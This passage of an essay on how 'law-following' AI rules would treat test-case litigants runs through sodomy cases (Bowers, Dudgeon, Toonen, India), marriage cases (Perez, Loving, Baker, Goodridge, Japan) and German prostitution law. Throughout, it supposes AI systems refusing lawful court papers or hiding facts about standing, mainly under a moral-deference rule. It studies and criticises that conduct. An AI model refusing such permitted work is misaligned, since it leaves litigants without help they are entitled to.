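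A lower court has to follow precedent because it decides cases, and similar cases should come out alike. That reason doesn't apply to an AI helping a litigant, because the AI doesn't decide the case. A defender of the prediction rule could cite Kennedy's word "proper" to argue that if an appeals court was right to follow *Bowers*, an AI could hardly be wrong to do the same, but this overlooks their different roles. The litigant's role is to ask for a change in the law, and lower courts can simply follow precedent because litigants do this.

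### Courts that did not wait for a conviction

Outside the United States, several challengers got a ruling without a conviction or even a charge. In Northern Ireland, police searched Jeffrey Dudgeon's home in 1976, took his private papers and questioned him about his sex life, but prosecutors never charged him. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981) that the law violated his right to respect for private life. The court accepted that the law's existence continuously affected him, because he had to abstain or risk prosecution. Frankfurter had heard much the same argument from the Poes and rejected it. Two decades after *Dudgeon*, Kennedy cited it to rebut the claim in *Bowers* that Western civilisation had always condemned such conduct.

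Nicholas Toonen, a campaigner in Tasmania, had even less evidence than Dudgeon that the law had harmed him. The Tasmanian police had not charged anyone under the state's sodomy provisions for years. He complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under a treaty on civil and political rights. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the committee accepted that the threat of enforcement and the law's effect on public opinion had harmed him personally, and it found a breach of his right to privacy. Tasmania defended the law partly on moral grounds. The committee replied that moral issues are not exclusively a domestic matter, because if they were, states could shield almost any intrusion from review. An AI in Hobart in 1994 that deferred to the law's moral standards would have had to choose between Tasmania's standard and the standard in a treaty Australia had signed.

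In India, a charity could challenge the sodomy law without a gay plaintiff. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, a colonial law of 1860, punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life imprisonment. The Naz Foundation, which works on HIV, challenged it in 2001 because the law drove gay men away from health services. The Delhi High Court first dismissed the petition because the law did not directly affect the charity, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for a hearing. In 2009 the High Court held that section 377 could not apply to consenting adults in private. It ruled that judges had to apply constitutional morality, meaning the values in the constitution, rather than popular morality.

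Suresh Kumar Koushal, a Delhi astrologer, was among those who appealed, and in 2013 the Supreme Court restored section 377. The court remarked that fewer than 200 prosecutions had been reported in 150 years. A new group of petitioners, including the dancer Navtej Singh Johar, challenged the law in 2016 and told the court that they were gay. In 2018 five judges ruled unanimously that the law no longer applied to sex between consenting adults.

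An AI that took its morality from the latest ruling would have changed its moral judgment of gay sex in 2009, 2013 and 2018, though the conduct had not changed. Between 2009 and 2013 it would have helped the Naz Foundation and refused Koushal, who was by then challenging the recognised standard. The moral-deference rule thus favours whichever side won most recently, and that is not always the conservative one. The other three rules would have let an AI help both sides with their court papers throughout.

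| Case | Who acted | What was unlawful | Help needed | Rules that would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poe | Patients and a doctor | Nothing they had done | A complaint | Moral deference |
| Griswold | A clinic director and a doctor | Advising married women on contraception | Setting up the clinic | Own-conduct, assistance and moral deference; prediction if the AI looks to the local courts |
| Bowers | A man whom police had charged | Sex at home with another man | A federal lawsuit | Moral deference, on most readings |
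| Lawrence | Two arrested men, an activist and lawyers | The sex that deputies reported | Pleas and appeals | Moral deference |
| Dudgeon | A man whom police had questioned | Sex with men | An application to the European Court | Moral deference |
| Toonen | A campaigner | Sex with men | A complaint to the UN committee | Moral deference, if the AI follows Tasmania's standard |
| India | A charity, then gay and lesbian petitioners | Sex that section 377 banned | Petitions to Indian courts | Moral deference, except in 2009–2013 |

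Only Griswold's clinic required help with an illegal act as part of the legal plan. In the sodomy cases, the police had already intervened or the court did not require them to, so an AI could have refused to assist any crime and still helped with all the litigation. These cases are therefore much less of a problem for law-following AI than one might have feared. But American courts are strict about standing, and a future challenger may have to break the law to bring a case, as Griswold did.

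### The exception that lawyers have

Lawyers also have to decide what to do when a client wants to break a law to test it. Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules forbids a lawyer to counsel or assist a client in conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. But the lawyer may explain the legal consequences of any plan, and may help the client make a "good faith effort" to find out whether a law is valid, what it means and what it covers.

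The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015) uses the same words, and the court recognises in a comment that finding out whether a statute is valid may require disobeying it. In another comment, it distinguishes analysing questionable conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime "with impunity". Griswold, by contrast, wanted a conviction she could appeal, and a lawyer who told her to keep the clinic small, open the door to the detectives and admit everything would have been helping her get one.

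The exception varies by state. New York's rule, as Maulsby (2020) quotes it in *Confronting the Ethics of Civil Disobedience*, bars help with "illegal" conduct, which is broader than "criminal", and has no clause about testing a law's validity. Maulsby, who practises legal ethics, thinks New York lawyers may still explain the risks of a planned breach and the good-faith arguments against the law. New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2* has both the good-faith clause and a separate exception for some conduct that state or local law expressly permits. The second exception would hardly be necessary if the good-faith clause covered everyone whose conduct was legally doubtful, so the clause seems to protect people who want a ruling, not people who simply want to carry on a business while the law remains unclear.

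These are also rules of professional discipline, which do not change the criminal law. A lawyer who counselled Griswold to open the clinic could have complied with Rule 1.2(d) and still fallen within the wording of Connecticut's accessory statute. Prosecutors may rarely charge lawyers for this, but an AI that strictly follows the own-conduct rule would still have to obey the accessory statute, even if a bar association would allow the advice. A developer who wants the exception has to write it into the AI's rules.

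### Could an AI use it?

A developer might allow an AI to help a user plan a breach of the law if the user wants a court ruling, cannot get one otherwise, will act openly, will do no more than the case requires, and puts no bystander at risk. Griswold meets all five conditions. A cannabis dealer who claims to be testing the drug laws does not, because he wants help with hundreds of sales, when one sale reported to the police would be enough for a test. Someone who sells untested medicine to strangers also fails, because the sales endanger those strangers.

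Some of these conditions are stricter than the lawyers' rule, which does not cover openness or bystanders. An AI has reason to be stricter because it often has only what the user types, while a lawyer meets the client, can ask to see documents, and may lose her licence if she helps with a sham. If claiming to have a test case were enough to get an AI's help, people would soon make the claim falsely. The AI could ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a draft complaint or the name of a lawyer who has agreed to take the case. This would exclude some honest people who have no lawyer, though getting arrested on purpose without one would be unwise.

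The AI should also look for ways to avoid the breach. It could help a user ask the prosecutor in writing whether he would bring charges, since a clear yes may be enough for standing. It could search for someone the police have already arrested, or for a state court that is more generous about standing than the federal courts. All of this is lawful, and an AI could offer it today under any rule except moral deference.

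An AI should also be careful before helping with a breach because test cases can backfire. An observer whom Douglas quoted in *Poe* said the 1940 decision led to the closing of every birth-control clinic in Connecticut. *Bowers* stood for seventeen years. Lawyers in a movement try to choose a sympathetic client and a good moment, and an AI that helped every willing individual might help bring the wrong case first. This is an argument for telling the user about the risk and putting her in touch with the movement's lawyers, but not for refusing to help if she still wants to go ahead.

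The exception is less clear when nobody has thought of a lawsuit yet. Suppose a user complains about a law that prosecutors have ignored for years and asks what can be done. A lawyer could explain that a court would probably dismiss her suit for lack of standing, and that being prosecuted would solve this problem. Any competent user would infer that she could get a hearing by breaking the law. If the lawyer went on to recommend that, the good-faith clause might still cover him, since the aim would be to determine the law's validity, but the idea of committing the crime would have come from him. For an AI talking to millions of people, a sensible rule would be to explain standing fully and truthfully and leave any suggestion of breaking the law to the user. If an AI hid the point about standing to avoid encouraging a crime, she could end up filing a suit that would probably be dismissed, as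 the Poes' was.

No version of the test-case exception covers people who aren't seeking a court ruling. Hardwick was not trying to determine the validity of Georgia's statute when the police came in, and Lawrence had taken no part in any campaign. If men like them had asked an AI with a strict assistance rule to help them find a partner or book a room for the night, it would have refused, even with the exception.

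## Test cases that start with a refused application: marriage rules

Unlike a sodomy law, which forbids an act and threatens punishment, a marriage rule usually just withholds a legal status. In the 1970s, two American men could hold a wedding without that being an offence, but no state would treat them as married. They could challenge this without breaking any law by applying for a marriage licence and suing the official who refused it.

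The refusal also gives a couple standing to sue. The Poes failed because most of the justices doubted that Connecticut would ever prosecute them, but a couple seeking to marry can point to an application the state has already refused. Applying and suing are both lawful, so an AI that followed the own-conduct rule or the assistance rule could fill in the form, draft the complaint and write the appeal. An AI that followed the moral-deference rule might refuse to do all three.

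Judges have described marriage in much the same terms. In *Baehr v. Lewin* (1993), judges of the Hawaii Supreme Court called it a "state-conferred legal status" and listed fourteen kinds of benefit that depend on it, from tax deductions to the right to sue over a spouse's wrongful death. In *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003), Chief Justice Margaret Marshall of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court wrote that every civil marriage has three partners: two willing spouses and an approving state. She called the state's marriage statute a licensing law.

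A couple who only want a ruling don't need to break the law, but people can still break it in a dispute over a marriage licence. A couple might lie on the form, or officials might issue licences that the law forbids, as San Francisco officials did in 2004.

### A ban that no court had struck down

Andrea Perez, who was white, and Sylvester Davis, who was Black, applied for a marriage licence in Los Angeles. The county clerk refused because California law barred him from licensing a marriage between a white person and anyone it classed as Negro, mulatto, Mongolian or Malay. The couple asked the California Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official do his duty, and won by four votes to three in *Perez v. Sharp* (1948).

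The clerk's lawyers argued that nonwhite races were physically and mentally inferior, that mixed couples came from the "dregs of society", and that their children would suffer rejection. Justice Roger Traynor found no scientific proof of inferiority, and blamed any rejection on the community's prejudice and the laws that perpetuated it. He held that the right to marry belongs to individuals, not to racial groups. A state that provides separate but equal railway carriages can say that each passenger still gets a seat, but a person barred from marrying his chosen partner can't simply take another one. Justice Douglas Edmonds cast the fourth vote on grounds of religious freedom, since the couple were Catholics and their church had no rule against the marriage.

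California's 1872 code described such marriages as "illegal and void" but set no criminal penalty for them. The 1850 statute it replaced had provided criminal penalties. Justice Jesse Carter pointed out in a concurring opinion that California's ban was purely declaratory, while every other state's carried a penalty. Perez and Davis were therefore not asking for help with an offence, though an AI that looked for the word "illegal" might conclude that they were. An AI following the own-conduct or assistance rule should have helped them.

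The case also shows that a careful forecast can be badly wrong. Justice John Shenk wrote in dissent that 29 other states had similar laws and that he could find no decision striking one down. He cited about twenty rulings, most of them directly on such marriages. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate a chance from a run of identical results, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. With no successes in twenty attempts, the chance of winning is 1/22, or less than 5%. The rule treats the rulings as independent, which they were not, and ignores how the war against Nazi Germany had changed opinion. (Carter quoted passages on racial purity from the couple's brief, then revealed that they came from *Mein Kampf*.) A good lawyer might have given Perez better odds than 5%, but few would have predicted a win.

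An AI following the prediction rule could still have drafted the petition, but one following the moral-deference rule would have had plenty of reasons to refuse. Shenk quoted several older judgments that called interracial marriage unnatural and credited the bans to "wise statesmanship", and an AI that deferred to the courts on morality in 1947 would have relied on judgments like those.

An AI that was merely helpful might also have prevented the case. California recognised interracial marriages from states that allowed them, and Carter quoted a scholar who asked whether the ban applied only to people who didn't know the law or couldn't afford the train fare. If Perez and Davis had asked an AI how to get married, it could have truthfully told them that the quickest way was to marry in one of those states. This would have been good advice if they only wanted to be married, but the ban would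 have stayed in force until another couple challenged it.

### The Lovings' trip to Washington

Virginia closed off this way around its ban. Its law voided any marriage between a white person and a "colored person" and made it a felony punishable by one to five years in prison. Another section applied the same punishment to couples who left the state to marry, intending to return, and then came back and lived together as husband and wife.

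The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) describes one such couple. Mildred Jeter, who was Black, and Richard Loving, who was white, married in Washington, D.C., in June 1958 and went home to Caroline County, Virginia. A grand jury indicted them that autumn, and they pleaded guilty on January 6, 1959. The judge sentenced them to a year in jail but suspended the sentence for 25 years, on condition that they leave Virginia and not return together during that time. He said that God had placed the races on separate continents and did not intend them to mix.

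Suppose the couple had asked an AI in May 1958 to help arrange the Washington wedding and mentioned that they would live in Virginia afterwards. The wedding was legal in Washington, but the trip was part of the Virginia offence. A friend who knew their plans and helped arrange the trip would have risked becoming an accomplice, so an AI following the own-conduct or assistance rule would have refused. If they hadn't mentioned going home, it would have had no reason to refuse. In either case, the AI could have told them about the Virginia statute. That might have been the most useful thing to do, because they could then have decided whether to settle in Washington before a judge gave them no choice.

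The prediction rule would probably have led to a refusal too, at least in 1958. Virginia's highest court had upheld the ban, and so had the courts of other states. In *Pace v. Alabama* (1883), the U.S. Supreme Court had also allowed a state to punish interracial adultery more severely than other adultery, reasoning that both offenders received the same sentence. The Court rejected that reasoning in a Florida case in 1964, and two justices added that they could not conceive of a valid law that made conduct criminal because of a person's skin colour. After that, an AI predicting how the last court that could hear the case would rule might well have expected the Lovings to win. It might then have helped another couple plan the kind of trip it would have refused to help the Lovings plan in 1958.

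The litigation itself required nothing illegal. In November 1963 the Lovings asked the Virginia trial court to set aside their sentence. The judge had not ruled after almost a year, so they also sued in federal court. The state judge denied their motion in January 1965, Virginia's highest court affirmed the convictions, and on June 12, 1967, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the ban had no legitimate purpose independent of racial discrimination. He said Virginia prohibited only interracial marriages involving white people, which showed that the ban was meant to maintain white supremacy. Sixteen states still had such laws when the Court ruled.

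An unmarried couple could in principle have challenged Virginia's rule lawfully by applying for a licence there and suing over the refusal, as Perez and Davis did. But the Lovings had gone home to live as a married couple, which was a crime in Virginia. During their years in Washington, an AI following the assistance rule could have helped with all their court papers, but it would have had to refuse to help them plan a visit to Caroline County together.

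### What to tell Baker and McConnell

Richard Baker and James McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Hennepin County, Minnesota, and the clerk refused it only because they were both men. A trial judge ruled that the clerk did not have to issue the licence and ordered him not to. The couple appealed, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Baker v. Nelson* (1971).

The Minnesota statute did not expressly ban same-sex marriage, but the court said the drafters had used "marriage" in the ordinary sense, and cited two dictionaries. It held that the statute did not authorise such marriages and that they were "accordingly prohibited". On the constitutional claims, Justice Peterson wrote that marriage as a union of man and woman was as old as the book of Genesis, and that the Fourteenth Amendment did not allow judges to restructure it. When the couple cited *Loving*, decided four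 years earlier, he answered that, as a matter of common sense, a restriction based on race was clearly different from one based on sex.

If the two men had asked an AI to write their court papers in 1971, and that AI had in some sense deferred to the law, it could have answered in at least three ways.

The AI could have correctly predicted that the couple would lose, and American appeals courts went on rejecting such claims for another two decades. The couple could still decide to sue after hearing this. But if the AI gave them only the forecast, they would have no court papers, and many people would take the answer as advice to give up. The prediction rule gives the AI no reason to stop at the forecast.

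If the AI had refused to help, Baker and McConnell would have learned nothing about their chances and might have concluded that their request was illegal. An AI that misread "accordingly prohibited" as describing a crime could even have told them so, though the court meant only that the state would not license the marriage. If the AI had refused out of moral deference instead, a more accurate legal analysis would not have changed its response.

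The AI could also have drafted the complaint and attached a warning, as a good lawyer does when a client wants to bring a weak claim. An AI following any rule except moral deference could have done this. The couple would have received the same forecast as in the first answer, along with a complaint to file.

An honest adviser would have warned Baker and McConnell about the harm a loss could do to other couples, as well as about their odds. They took their case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which dismissed it in 1972 in one line, "for want of a substantial federal question". At the time, the Court had to decide appeals of this kind, so even a dismissal without reasons counted as a ruling on the merits, and lower federal courts had to follow it. Some judges were still citing it against couples in 2014, so much of the harm from the defeat fell on other couples.

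An AI trying to help might also have found a safer way to sue. The Hawaii Supreme Court later remarked that the Minnesota couple apparently made no claim under their state's constitution. A suit that relied only on state law could not have reached the U.S. Supreme Court, so a loss would have bound only Minnesota. The couple would very likely still have lost. In 1974, two men in Washington State invoked their state's equal rights amendment, and the court held that the nature of marriage, not their sex, kept them from getting a licence.

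### When the definition is the obstacle

A Kentucky court had similarly told two women in 1973 that the state was not preventing them from marrying, because what they proposed was not a marriage. An AI could make the same mistake without disapproving of anyone. Language models learn what words mean from how people have used them, and a model trained on text from 1973 might have gently corrected the women's use of the word "marriage" instead of answering their legal question. The correction would have helped them no more than an open refusal, and they might not have recognized it as a refusal.

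The argument from definition first failed in Hawaii. Three couples applied for marriage licences in December 1990, and the health department refused them. A trial judge dismissed their suit on October 1, 1991, before anyone had presented evidence. The state had argued that its marriage law was a statement of the community's moral values and did not burden the couples, and that the couples could not satisfy the definition of marriage. In May 1993 the Hawaii Supreme Court called the argument from definition circular, observed that trial judges are not the ultimate authorities on divine will, and compared the argument to the Virginia courts' reasoning in *Loving*.

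The court nevertheless rejected the couples' broadest claim, that they had a fundamental right to marry. It asked whether same-sex marriage was rooted in the "traditions and collective conscience of our people", and found that it was not. But Hawaii's constitution forbids sex discrimination, and the marriage law let a woman marry a man but not a woman. The state therefore had to show that the restriction served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. An AI that predicted the result from the community's moral views would have been right about the fundamental-right claim and wrong about the sex-discrimination claim. Courts rely on accepted morality for some questions and exclude it from others, so a developer who tells an AI to adopt "the courts' moral standard" is assuming that courts use the same standard throughout.

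The case went back to a trial judge. Lawmakers reacted to the decision that sent it back by redefining marriage in 1994, according to the Commission on Sexual Orientation and the Law (1995), which the legislature had asked to study the benefits of marriage. The trial judge ruled for the couples in December 1996. In 1998 voters amended the constitution to let the legislature reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples, and the Hawaii Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's ruling in *Baehr v. Miike* (1999). Same-sex couples could not marry in Hawaii until the legislature changed the law again in 2013.

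California's legislature had moved faster in 1933. On January 27, an appeals court held that the state's ban did not cover a marriage between a white woman and a Filipino man. By April 20, the legislature had amended the code to cover such marriages. An AI forecasting a test case should therefore predict both the court's ruling and the chance that the legislature will undo a win.

### Massachusetts and the clerk's refusal

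In March and April 2001, town clerks in Massachusetts turned away seven couples who applied for marriage licences, either denying the licence or refusing to accept the form. The couples had already used the legal protections open to them, including joint adoption and powers of attorney. Even so, Hillary Goodridge had trouble seeing her partner and their newborn daughter at the hospital. An AI that expected their lawsuit to fail could have helped with this kind of paperwork in the meantime.

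On May 7, 2002, a judge ruled against the couples, reasoning that the legislature could limit marriage to couples who were theoretically capable of procreation. The state's highest court reversed him by four votes to three on November 18, 2003. Marshall agreed that the marriage statute could not be read to allow same-sex couples to marry, but held that excluding them violated the state constitution's guarantees of liberty and equality. She acknowledged that many people hold deep moral convictions against same-sex marriage and many hold equally deep ones in favor, and wrote that "Neither view answers the question before us." She also quoted *Lawrence*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided that June, on the duty of judges to define everyone's liberty without imposing their own moral code. An AI looking to the judgment for a moral view of the couples' relationships would therefore have found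 equality and respect for individual choice, but no position on the morality of homosexuality itself.

The state argued that *Loving* had followed public opinion, because by 1967 bans on interracial marriage were quickly disappearing. Marshall replied that the California court had decided *Perez* in 1948, when segregation was commonplace and there was no consensus against such bans.

O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for law-following AI when the agents work for governments. Such an agent in a Massachusetts clerk's office in 2001 would have had to refuse the licences, just as the human clerks did. That would not have harmed the couples' lawsuit, which started from the refusal. An online form that accepted only one bride and one groom would have caused them more trouble, because they might then have had no refusal to show a judge. An agent in that job should let couples submit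 the application, then refuse it in writing and give the legal ground.

The *Goodridge* decision was the first in which a state's highest court ruled for same-sex marriage, and the U.S. Supreme Court followed almost a dozen years later (Brown, 2016, *Goodridge v. Department of Human Health*). James Obergefell, the lead plaintiff in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), had married John Arthur in Maryland when Arthur was dying, and their home state of Ohio would not name Obergefell as the surviving spouse on the death certificate. Obergefell had broken no law either. The Court held by five votes to four that every state must license same-sex marriages and recognise those from other states, and it expressly overruled *Baker v. Nelson*. Justice Kennedy wrote that many opponents of such marriages reasoned from decent and honourable premises, but that a state could not turn their view into law and so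 demean the people it excluded.

| Case | First loss in court | Eventual win | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | None; only the clerk refused | October 1948, state supreme court | – |
| Loving | January 1959, criminal conviction | June 1967, U.S. Supreme Court | 8 years |
| Baker | By October 1971, when the state supreme court affirmed | June 2015, when *Obergefell* overruled it | Nearly 44 years |
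| Baehr | October 1991, trial court | 2013, by statute | 22 years |
| Goodridge | May 2002, trial court | November 2003, state supreme court | 18 months |
| Obergefell | November 2014, federal appeals court | June 2015, U.S. Supreme Court | Under 8 months |

The later cases look quick partly because the earlier ones had taken so long. An adviser could have correctly warned both Baker and the Goodridges that no state's highest court had yet ordered licences for same-sex couples. But the Goodridges, unlike Baker, had the 1993 ruling in Hawaii and a 1999 ruling in Vermont that required equal benefits for same-sex couples.

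### Japan, December 2026

Same-sex couples in Japan are using the same method, and their cases are still open. According to Global Voices' *Denied by the State, demanded by the streets* (2026), thirteen couples sued the government in district courts across the country on February 14, 2019. Their first loss was in the Osaka District Court in 2022. In March 2024 the Sapporo High Court became the first high court to hold that excluding same-sex couples from marriage is unconstitutional, and high courts ruled the same way in four more cases.

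The sixth did not. In November 2025 the Tokyo High Court held that the law could reasonably define a family as a couple and their children, as The Independent's *Court's ruling against same-sex marriage sets up a Japan Supreme Court decision* reported. In March 2026 the Supreme Court sent all six appeals to its Grand Bench of fifteen justices. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court to Issue Unified Ruling on Same-Sex Marriage* reported that a decision was likely in 2027 or later.

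Meanwhile another couple has won on a narrower point. Rei and Coralie Watanabe-Prosper married in France in 2018, and in 2023 sent their marriage certificate to the city of Amagasaki, where Rei has her family register. The mayor refused it, saying that marriage in Japan "is between a man and a woman" (Fakti.bg, *Historic ruling in Japan*). On December 1, 2026, a family court ordered the city to accept the certificate. The constitution bases marriage on the consent of "both sexes". The judge agreed that its drafters had a man and a woman in mind, but held that the wording did not exclude anyone else. He also relied on growing public acceptance (*'Groundbreaking' Japan court ruling recognises overseas same-sex marriage*, 2026), and no longer considered the possibility of natural procreation an element of marriage (*Durchbruch für die Ehe für alle in Japan*, in German). The ruling does not bind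 other courts, and as of December 4 the city was still considering an appeal.

A developer who wanted an AI to share Japan's legally recognised morality would have trouble identifying it. Five high court rulings favour the couples, one favours the government, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi opposes same-sex marriage. A 2023 poll by the conservative newspaper *Yomiuri* found that 66% of the public supported it. An AI following any of the other three rules would not need to identify that morality before helping a couple register a foreign marriage or write a brief.

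The AI would still have to be careful when estimating the couples' chances. The plaintiffs in the six main cases sued for damages, and Jiji Press reports that the high courts dismissed the damages claims in all six, including the five in which they found the law unconstitutional. If the AI relied only on the orders at the end of the judgments, it would conclude that the couples had lost every time.

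## Challenges to a good-morals standard: prostitution in German law

When Chief Justice Marshall ruled for the Massachusetts couples, she could say that neither side's moral convictions answered the legal question. A German judge applying a good-morals clause can't say this, because the clause makes accepted morality the legal question. Prostitution in Germany before 2002 is therefore the most direct test of what an AI would do if it deferred to legal morality.

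### Legal work, void contracts

Prostitution was legal, and the state taxed the earnings. *Drucksache 14/5958*, in which the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) printed the reasons for a 2001 reform bill, cites estimates that about 400,000 people worked as prostitutes and that more than a million men a day used their services. But most courts held a prostitute's agreement with her customer void under section 138, so she could not sue if he refused to pay.

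Kassandra e.V. describes further consequences. A sex worker injured in a traffic accident could not sue for lost earnings. She also could not get health insurance under her real occupation, which might leave her without cover when she needed it. Until 1973 a criminal law against procuring also kept sex workers from renting flats to work in. By 2000 most lawyers thought that the good-morals standard did not automatically void a brothel's lease, though it still voided the sale of sex itself.

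The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, had taken the harshest view in 1965, when it equated prostitution with the activity of a professional criminal. The constitution protects the free choice of an occupation, but the court held that this protection did not cover socially harmful activities, even if no criminal law forbade them. It reasoned that the freedom would mean nothing for such an occupation, since the state could forbid everyone to practise it. Grupp and Stelkens (2026), in *Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)*, a model answer to a law-school problem, point out that the freedom still has some effect if the legislature has not banned a harmful occupation, because officials cannot ban it without a statute. They think the legislature, not the courts, should decide which occupations to ban. The drafters of the 2001 bill noted that no court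 had yet corrected the 1965 ruling.

The criminal code also punished anyone who "promoted" prostitution by running a business that offered prostitutes more than bare accommodation. Promotion could include providing a discreet and upscale atmosphere, maintaining high standards of hygiene, or letting the women decide how to deal with customers. An AI following the assistance rule in 1990 would therefore have had to refuse to write a hygiene plan for a brothel, but it could have helped the owner rent out a bare room. It would have refused in order to obey a criminal law, not out of moral deference. That law was meant to protect prostitutes, but in practice it discouraged decent working conditions.

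### The café owner who would not use a straw man

Felicitas Weigmann ran Café Pssst in Berlin and advertised it in newspapers as offering "more than just" good drinks. Men could talk to prostitutes at the bar and, if a woman agreed, go with her to one of the rooms Weigmann rented out at the back. The women decided whether, when and how they worked, and Weigmann kept in regular contact with the police vice and drug units.

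The authorities revoked her bar licence. The licensing statute required licence holders to be reliable, which excluded anyone likely to "promote immorality". The officials argued that Weigmann did so by running a bar and a brothel together. *Sittenwidrigkeit der nackten Bürgerin?*, a commentary that strongly supports the later judgment, gives a less flattering account of their motives. Berlin officials tolerated discreet brothels as long as the owner kept the bar and the brothel formally separate, which got round the Federal Administrative Court's rulings. They advised Weigmann to hire a straw man to run the brothel on paper, and acted against her only after she refused.

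An AI asked for practical advice might well have recommended the straw man, as the officials had. It would have saved the business without any court having to reconsider whether prostitution was immoral. But it would have been bad advice for Weigmann, who wanted legal and social recognition for prostitution.

She sued in Berlin's administrative court. An AI following any rule except moral deference could have helped her. Under moral deference, the AI would first have had to decide whether the café offended good morals, which was the question before the court.

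### Fifty letters

The court ruled for Weigmann on December 1, 2000. It said that the licensing statute protects orderly life in society on the basis of norms that people generally accept. The court therefore had to determine what people actually think rather than what they ought to think, which is an empirical question that a judge cannot answer by consulting only his own conscience. The court added that it was not passing moral judgment on anyone, and that the statute covered only conduct visible from outside and capable of harming the public.

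A police inspector testified that an unsuspecting visitor to the bar would notice nothing, because the women wore ordinary clothes and did not approach anyone. The Berlin court could have decided the case on that basis, but it also asked whether prostitution was still immoral at all. In 1990 the Federal Administrative Court had held that a judge could infer prevailing convictions from official practice, court decisions and the public's reaction to both. The Berlin judges examined each of these and also looked beyond them.

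Earlier court decisions were against Weigmann, but the judges gave them little weight because they thought the administrative courts had been repeating one another without looking for new evidence. Official practice favoured her, since the authorities tolerated discreet brothels and had even suggested how she could keep hers. Press and television coverage was broadly sympathetic. The governing parties had announced a bill to stop prostitution contracts being treated as immoral, and a substantial minority in parliament had voted for earlier bills. Opinion polls showed acceptance, though the court said that polls alone could not establish a consensus in a representative democracy.

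Finally, the court wrote to 50 academics, associations, trade unions and church bodies to ask how society now judged prostitution practised freely and without accompanying crime. Seventeen answered, 11 said they could not speak for their members, and 22 did not reply. Weigmann submitted another 14 statements from a survey that the women's commissioner in Kiel and prostitutes' associations had carried out in 1995 and 1996. Most replies treated prostitution as a social reality and supported the planned bill. Some respondents objected to all prostitution on Christian ethical grounds, but even they treated the legal consequences as a separate question and wanted better legal protection for the women.

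The court's survey is weak as social science. Only about a third of the organisations gave a view, and the question excluded coercion and crime, which many opponents object to most. The commentary also notes that the court asked about prostitution, although the case was about running a brothel. It suggests that the judges may have wanted to undermine the old doctrine across the whole legal system. Still, they had asked people outside the courts, which the earlier judges apparently had not done.

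The authorities could also argue that the café violated the women's human dignity, whatever the public thought. The court answered that protecting a prostitute's dignity against her will violates her freedom to decide for herself, which is part of that dignity, and entrenches her disadvantages.

### The Prostitution Act

The legislature settled the matter a year later with the Prostitution Act of December 20, 2001. The Act gave prostitutes an enforceable claim to the agreed fee, and its drafters wrote that section 138 no longer applied to these agreements. It gave customers no right to demand sex. It also repealed the offence of promoting prostitution through good working conditions.

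To show that values had changed, the drafters cited the Berlin judgment, the court's survey, and a 1999 poll in which 68% of respondents favoured legal recognition of prostitution. They wrote that most of the organisations questioned did not consider prostitution immoral. This overstated the result, because only 17 of the 50 had given a view. The judges had also cited the coming bill as evidence of changed values, so the judgment and the bill were less independent than they looked.

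Germans still disagreed about prostitution after the Act. The Greens had introduced a bill to end legal discrimination against prostitutes in 1990, but parliament took another eleven years to pass the Act. In *Reglementierung von Prostitution*, an expert opinion for the federal family ministry, Renzikowski describes the Act as a compromise on the lowest common political denominator. He thinks parliament wanted to avoid appearing to approve of prostitution. Some critics wanted the law to treat prostitution as an occupation like any other. Others held that it was incompatible with women's dignity and that the Act had mainly helped pimps.

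Weigmann responded by offering her staff employment contracts with a 40-hour week and a share of the profits, according to DW's *Barely Legal and Already Paying Tax*. The right to sue for a fee mattered less than its supporters may have hoped. A 2007 paper by the Bundestag's research service found no such lawsuits in recent years. But the Act changed how courts approached brothels. In 2009, Berlin's administrative court refused to ban one near the city's main shopping street, declining to decide on moral grounds because the law authorising prostitution did not rest on them (The Local, *Berlin court refuses to ban brothel near posh neighbourhood*, 2009).

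### How the Constitutional Court found the moral law in 1957

The Federal Constitutional Court had treated accepted morality as a matter of fact in 1957, before the Berlin court did, but with the opposite result. Günter R., who had been convicted under Paragraph 175 of the criminal code, which banned sex between men, argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to develop his personality freely. The constitution makes the "moral law" a limit on this right. The court accepted that the right covered sexuality, but held that homosexual acts unequivocally violated the moral law. *The Federal Constitutional Court Rules on the Constitutionality of Paragraph 175 (1957)*, from German History in Documents and Images, translates much of the decision into English.

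The judges acknowledged that it was difficult to establish what the moral law required. They relied on the teaching of the two large Christian churches, from which much of the population took its moral standards. They said that neither a judge's personal moral feelings nor the opinions of particular sections of the population could decide the matter. They also noted that German lawmakers had always justified punishing homosexuality by referring to the people's moral views.

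This second piece of evidence is partly circular. The court used lawmakers' statements that the public condemned homosexuality to prove that it did, which then helped to justify the punishment. The court heard expert witnesses, but asked them how male and female homosexuality differed, not what the public thought. In 1929 a parliamentary committee had voted to repeal Paragraph 175, so people had seriously disagreed about it within living memory. The judges dismissed contrary opinions as "a few observations", largely from "partisan circles", that had not changed the general view.

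They conceded that morality could change, for instance if medical research showed that homosexuality was unavoidable. Günter R. pointed out that several Western European countries had already stopped punishing it. The court replied that those countries might have done so only for practical reasons, and that in any case their laws did not show what Germans thought.

Both courts refused to rely on a judge's own morality, but they treated dissent differently. The Constitutional Court discounted dissenters because they were partisan, although people who challenge a standard nearly always are. The Berlin court accepted statements Weigmann submitted from a survey that prostitutes' associations had helped carry out. It also treated the minority votes for earlier bills as evidence that parliament as a whole no longer clearly condemned prostitution. Unlike Günter R., who had to prove that morality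 had changed, Weigmann needed to show only that the old consensus had broken down.

### Asking an AI in 1999

Suppose a developer had told an AI to defer to legal morality, and in 1999, before the Berlin judgment, somebody asked it whether Café Pssst offended good morals.

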